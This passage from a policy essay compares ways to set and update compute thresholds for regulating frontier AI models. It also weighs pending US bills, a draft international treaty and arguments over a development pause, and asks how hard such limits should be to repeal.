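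California considered a similar arrangement and rejected it twice. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year, with the approval of a new board. Early drafts of SB 53 gave that power to the attorney general. The legislature removed it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and at the same time raised the annual revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million.

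Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on training compute is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the mistaken public estimates for Claude show.

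New York's RAISE Act also writes the 10^26 threshold into the statute. A new office in the state's financial regulator will report on large developers every year, but changing the threshold most likely takes a vote of the legislature there too. Illinois has a similar law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). If California revised its threshold, the states' rules could differ until the others followed.

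When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and asked that regulators be able to update the rules. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers (Anthropic, 2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. At sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months, roughly the time since Newsom signed SB 53. If legislators adopted 10^25 in January 2027, they would need another tenfold cut by spring 2028.

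A statute could avoid these repeated votes by lowering the threshold automatically, for example by dividing it by six each year. But any error in that rate would compound. After three years, the threshold would be more than three times too low if the true annual gain were fourfold, and about 37 times too high if it were twentyfold.

A statute could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the law narrow, but the threshold would track spending instead of danger. Nesov guesses that the training run Anthropic has put off until January will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That run would set the threshold at 1.5 × 10^26, so most of this year's Claude models would fall outside the rule. Companies would also have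 to disclose the size of their largest runs, which most keep secret.

### Capability tests, revenue and research budgets

A capability threshold, based on tests of what a model can do, avoids the problem of changing compute requirements. Anthropic suggests that such a threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a capability threshold suits limits on release better than limits on training. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

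Combining many tests in one score helps only partly. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one involving images. A law based on an overall score could therefore miss a model that was unusually good at hacking. A threshold based on the speed of progress could also be triggered wrongly. In simulations with no acceleration, the same researchers' method for detecting it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

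Company size is easier to check, especially when a company publishes audited accounts. Better algorithms do not reduce a developer's revenue, so a size test can keep covering a company whose models come to need less compute to train. But it would miss a small group that built a dangerous model on a modest budget. Anthropic's proposal combines the two tests, covering only developers that use more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company of any size could therefore still avoid coverage by training efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold.

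California may drop the size condition for some duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies. Such standards cannot become outdated the way a compute threshold can, but they would give many more companies a reason to lobby against the law.

For a pause, the total research effort may matter more than any single training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. Counting all the work would stop a company from avoiding the limit by splitting it into smaller runs. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. They admit that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating,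 but argue that extra audits could limit the error to about 6%. A fixed share would still allow faster progress each year as chips and methods improved.

### The power to lower is also the power to raise

| Type of threshold | Who controls it | How a hostile government could weaken it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute figure | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Amend the figure | The line drifts, but the Commission can still designate models |
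| SB 53 and RAISE compute figures | State legislatures | Pass a bill, or ignore advice to lower the line | The line drifts |
| Automatic index | The formula in the statute | Pass a law to suspend it | Errors in the formula compound |
| Capability test | Whoever chooses the tests and the pass mark | Choose easier criteria for exemption | Tests go out of date |
| Revenue or spending | Usually the legislature | Raise the amount | Growth and inflation bring in more companies |

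American limits on chip exports have shown both sides of this trade-off. The Commerce Department closed the gap in its October 2022 rule about a year later, without a new act of Congress. A later administration used the same freedom to relax the licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026.

Writing the number into a statute protects it from that kind of reversal, but a hostile government may be able to weaken the limit by leaving the number unchanged. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, four years without an update weaken the threshold as much as raising it about 1,300-fold (6^4). At fourfold a year, the effect is the same as raising it 256-fold. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year, four years would have the effect of roughly doubling the threshold, and a rigid number would be the safer choice. The case for letting an agency revise the threshold therefore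 depends heavily on algorithmic progress staying fast.

A statute could let the agency lower the threshold by itself but require the legislature to approve any increase. That would prevent a hostile agency from raising the threshold on its own, but the agency could still refuse to lower it. The rule would also make it hard to exempt companies that had crossed the threshold with ordinary models, and there would be more of these companies each time the threshold was lowered.

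## What would make a limit on AI hold across elections, and should it be hard to undo?

A limit on AI would be most likely to last if both parties voted for it, if it stayed in force when officials did nothing, and if foreign rivals accepted a similar one. No proposal now before Congress has all three features. Germany's nuclear phase-out is harder to reverse because reactors have been demolished. An AI limit would lack that physical protection, so its supporters would depend more on law and public opinion. Whether the law should be hard to repeal depends largely on how likely the limit is to be a mistake.

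### The proposals

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and Republican Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (press release, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

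Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July with five co-sponsors, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He is not formally on the revised version, which Democrat Lori Trahan leads. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the SAFE and MONITOR bills. ARI and its allies had asked for this, but it may lose Republican votes. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

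Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, would instead stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Companies could still train new models in the data centres they already have. The House version has nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When the sponsors announced the plan in March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

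In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has written its rules. The summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released a model that its president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A regulator might have to decide immediately whether the ban covered products already on sale.

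The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, has published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, and restrict research into better training methods. The research restriction matters because, if training became six times more efficient each year, within about two and a half years 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 10^26. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

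| Proposal | Sponsors | Status on 5 December 2026 | What would end the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Two Democrats, one Republican | Discussion draft | Regulator relaxes its rules, or repeal |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Introduced on 3 December | Approval of each model, or repeal |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan, Democrat | Revised after a bipartisan first version | Regulator declines to use its power, or repeal |
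| Data centre moratorium | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Introduced in both chambers | A later law that expressly ends it |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders, Casar | Announced in September | For the pause, a working regulator; for the ban, only repeal |
| Draft treaty | None in government | Published in November 2025 | Members agree that development is safe, or leave |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

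### Eight design choices

Cross-party support seems to have helped in Germany, where the cross-party phase-out law of 2011 has outlasted the 2002 law, which only the governing parties passed. But Poland's lower house voted overwhelmingly to leave the landmine treaty. Broad agreement protects a rule against a change of government, but not against a threat that changes every party's mind at once. For AI, that threat might be a Chinese lead in military systems. The SAFE bill's single Republican sponsor is a start, but even with all 54 expected Democratic senators behind it, the bill would need six Republican votes and President Trump's signature.

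All three regulatory bills would be statutes, so a president could not cancel them with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. But a restriction can also last without a statute. The American halt to nuclear tests has continued for 28 years since its statutory ban ended, because no president has seen enough to gain from testing. A statute can also leave the important decision to officials, as the SAFE draft does with limits on the growth of capabilities. A president who disliked such limits could appoint a CAISI director who set none.

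The MONITOR bill has a better default because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay off the market, much as expiring licences closed Taiwan's reactors. But Taiwan's default lasted only until a new legislative majority rewrote the licensing rules. Companies would probably also press for a clause that approves a model automatically if the regulator misses a deadline, like the 30-day rule for American drug trials. With that clause, an understaffed regulator would let through models it hadn't had time to review.

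Germany's experience gives only modest support for compensating companies that lose from a restriction. Its payments ended the utilities' lawsuits, but they do not explain why the owners lost interest in running reactors. Germany owed most of the money because it had broken the terms of a negotiated exit. This suggests caution in writing AI licensing laws, because promising developers long, secure licences could make a later limit expensive.

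Owners of acid-rain permits had a reason to defend the cap that gave the permits their value. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills might create a similar group, because both rely on independent organisations to check models, and those organisations would want the checks to stay compulsory. But they might not want the checks to stay strict, since an auditor can earn as much from an easy standard as from a hard one. After Dodd-Frank, banks that had begun to reorganise likewise seemed to prefer a weak law to none. The SAFE bill would have the government do the testing, so fewer private groups would defend the law, but fewer testers would need to please the companies.

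Setting a condition for ending a moratorium can make it politically harder to end early. When England halted fracking in 2019, the government said the halt would stay unless new evidence showed that fracking was safe. Liz Truss lifted it in 2022 without such evidence, which made her decision easy to attack, and Rishi Sunak cited the party's manifesto when he restored it. But a badly chosen condition can end a restriction too soon. The 1992 American law restricting nuclear tests allowed them again if any other country tested, so tests by India and Pakistan ended the legal ban even though neither country was America's main nuclear rival.

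The AI proposals set quite different conditions for ending a limit. Under the data centre bill, only a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium" could end it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This would prevent a court from deciding that a vaguer AI law had ended the moratorium by implication, but it sets no standard for when AI is safe enough. The pause in the superintelligence bill would end once the regulator had rules and a review process. An administration hostile to the pause could meet that condition by writing weak rules quickly.

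A sunset clause forces the legislature to reconsider a law. Congress has renewed the rider on embryo editing every year since 2015, but as part of spending bills it has to pass anyway. A law that must be renewed by itself is more likely to lapse. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. Supporters of an AI pause who had to accept a sunset would therefore have a better chance of keeping the pause if they attached its renewal to the annual defence bill.

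Reciprocal duties matter most where rivals could use a technology against each other. The landmine treaty failed Russia's neighbours partly because Russia had never joined. But reciprocal duties don't guarantee that a treaty will last. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty while Russia was still a party and wanted to keep it. Among the AI proposals, only the draft treaty contains reciprocal duties. The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Its domestic limits would apply whether or not other countries agreed.

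### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

A nuclear phase-out becomes harder to reverse each year as plants are dismantled. A pause in AI development dismantles nothing, so the cost of restarting (R in the earlier condition for repeal, G > F + R) would stay close to zero.

Meanwhile, the gain from lifting the pause (G) would grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-year pause stops all large training runs while the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year and methods become three times as efficient each year. After the pause, a company using the same share of the chips as before could start a run with (2 × 3)^2 = 36 times the effective computing power of its last one. Researchers call this build-up an overhang. It makes ending the pause more tempting each year, but also more dangerous, because capabilities could jump as soon as the pause ended.

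The data centre moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, at least in the United States, but not the improvement in methods. The draft treaty tries to slow both. A halt long enough to shut chip factories would be more like a nuclear phase-out, because the most advanced chips come from a few plants that took years to build and need specialised staff. Even then, the model files and published research would survive.

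Foreign rivals also matter more for an AI pause than for a nuclear phase-out. France's reactors did not make Germany's phase-out harder to keep, and Germany could buy their electricity when it ran short. A Chinese company that kept training during an American pause would add to G every month. In this respect an AI pause is closer to the landmine treaty, which Finland left because of what Russia might do.

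### Attention and the polls

Freitas-Groff attributes the survival of many referendum results to fading attention, but this is unlikely to protect a limit on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

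"Guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety report to a complete halt, so the 91% is poor evidence of support for a pause. Two other polls are more relevant. A 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never exist. Hashim and colleagues' publication, *Transformer*, reported a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Neither poll shows how voters would react three years into a pause if China had overtaken the United States or a promising medical system were unused.

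Public attention makes it harder to stop enforcing a restriction quietly, though it also leaves the restriction more exposed to repeal if opinion turns. Congress was able to block enforcement of the light bulb standards through a budget clause because few people were watching. An administration that quietly dismissed its AI inspectors in 2027 would probably face hearings.

For now, politicians in both parties seem to think that voters want action. In *Transformer* articles, Trahan urges Democrats not to wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails, and Nathaniel Moran urges his fellow Republicans to offer safeguards that still let America move fast. The companies will be paying attention too, and *Transformer* expects AI money in the 2028 campaign to far exceed what donors spent on the midterms.

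### The dispute over a pause

Advocates of a pause argue that lawmakers and safety researchers need time that the companies will not otherwise give them. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders says Congress is "way behind where it should be" in understanding the technology. Many advocates add that acting too late is worse than acting too early, because mistakes with superintelligence might be impossible to correct. The industry objects mainly to the cost. A representative of the Data Center Coalition told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services".

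Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, objects on other grounds. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Present conditions are lucky. Progress needs enormous data centres that governments can track, several companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A halt could end all of that.
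2. A pause works only with an enforceable treaty. Otherwise chips, money and talent will move to a country that refuses to join.
3. A treaty takes much longer to negotiate than a domestic moratorium takes to pass.
4. The coalition for a pause includes people worried about jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies. Most of these groups have more influence than people worried about catastrophe, and many of their politicians want a victory before the presidential primaries.
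5. Congress, if it acted at all, would therefore pass the domestic half first and leave the treaty for later, which Leicht considers worse than doing nothing.

Leicht also doubts that Congress would act. Ideas that unite the left of one party with the right of the other have seldom become law, and Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data centre bill within hours. Leicht would start with transparency rules, build a closely supervised market for outside testing, and then use narrow laws to fix the problems the tests reveal.

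One reply is that Leicht, writing a week after the bill appeared, underestimated how far moderates would move. He saw no moderate version of the pause that a radical proposal could help. The SAFE draft, which appeared eight months later with a Republican sponsor, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Sanders bill may not have caused this change, since the summer's AI hacking incidents explain it at least as well. Leicht could also say that a regulator with its own testers is close to what he recommended.

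Advocates can answer the argument about treaties by writing a law that takes effect only when other countries accept matching limits. That would avoid a unilateral pause, but the pause might never start. The treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not, 30 years after it opened for signature. Leicht expects politicians to drop such a condition to get a quick win. That seems plausible in an election year, but it is a guess, because nobody has written such a bill.

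Some advocates accept that a pause can't pass now and want a text ready for the aftermath of a disaster. Germany's experience suggests they could be right about timing, since Merkel extended reactor lives and then, because of Fukushima, decided within a year to close the reactors. Leicht would then worry about which text was ready. The data centre bill exists, but no government backs the treaty it would need.

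Leicht notes that the broad coalition against AI worked well when it only had to stop legislation, as it did with preemption. This helps his opponents' case, because once a pause was law, defending it would also mean stopping legislation, in this case a repeal. The coalition might therefore be much better at keeping a pause than at designing one. But if Leicht is right about the design, the country could be stuck with a poor version for years.

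### Should one Congress bind the next?

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones build, and that laws with fixed expiry dates would leave people unable to plan. Anglo-American law has mostly settled on a middle position, in which statutes last until a legislature repeals them, but one legislature cannot stop the next from repealing them.

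Attempts to get around this have fared badly. The Affordable Care Act allowed Congress to abolish the law's cost-control board only by passing a special resolution in 2017, with a three-fifths vote in each house. Congress passed no such resolution, then abolished the board with an ordinary law in 2018.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that legislatures should be free to entrench statutes. They find no good basis in the US Constitution for the rule against it, and they note that governments often bind their successors anyway, such as by borrowing money or destroying irreplaceable things. Entrenchment would help with the commitment problem, because people could rely more on a promise that a later majority could not easily break.

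The usual objection is that it would let a temporary majority take decisions away from later voters. A government that expected to lose would be the most tempted to do this. Biden's administration published its chip export framework five days before leaving office, and under Posner and Vermeule's rule a departing majority in Congress could have made a similar measure very hard to repeal. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport propose a fairer version in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), under which a law could require a supermajority for repeal only if a supermajority had passed it. The Senate's 60-vote practice already has roughly this effect on most bills, though a simple majority of senators could abolish it.

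Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that politicians can protect a policy as effectively by changing who has power as by passing a formal rule against repeal. For example, they can redraw districts, give a group the vote or strengthen an interest group that will defend the policy. Levinson and Sachs say lawyers treat the formal rule as suspect but much of the rest as normal politics. Germany's requirement to dismantle reactors without delay is a good example of protecting a policy without a formal rule against repeal, because it leaves future parliaments with less to decide even though it doesn't claim to bind them.

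The same reasoning applies to governments that decline to restrict AI. A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back. Hospitals, armies and tax offices that come to depend on AI will resist limits they would once have accepted. The next Congress will therefore inherit constraints either way, and anyone who objects to binding successors has the same reason to object to some kinds of inaction. The two may not be equally bad, since a formal rule against repeal deliberately removes a choice that voters might want, while dependence on AI builds up through many decisions that people had their own reasons to make.

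### Firm rules or revisable ones?

Uncertainty about AI does not by itself favour either kind of rule. Suppose that entrenchment works perfectly, and let q be the chance that the limit is a mistake. Making the limit hard to undo is then worthwhile if

(1 − q) × r × H > q × s × C

Here r is the chance that a later government would wrongly repeal a good limit, and H is the harm if it did. s is the chance that a later government would have corrected a bad limit, and C is the loss from keeping that limit.

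With invented figures of r = 30%, H = 100, s = 50% and C = 50, a 40% chance of a mistake (q) makes the left side 18 and the right side 10, so the limit should be firm. If q is 60%, the sides are 12 and 15, so the limit should be easy to change. The two sides are equal when q is about 55%. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone will set H so high that a firm limit is better at almost any q, while someone who expects AI to cure major diseases soon will set C much higher.

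Rapid learning raises s, because a later government will know more about which limits were mistakes. This complicates the common argument that a pause buys time to learn, since a pause meant for learning has to be easy enough to end if it proves unnecessary. Supporters who think they already know a pause is necessary have a better argument for making it permanent.

Different parts of a law can also have different values of C. Reporting duties and inspection powers do little harm if they prove unnecessary, and they provide the evidence later governments need to judge stricter limits, so there is a good case for making them hard to remove. A cap on the growth of capabilities could do far more harm if it were wrong. Congress could make the cap expire after a few years unless it votes to renew it, but the cap's supporters would have to accept that it might lapse, as the assault weapons ban did.
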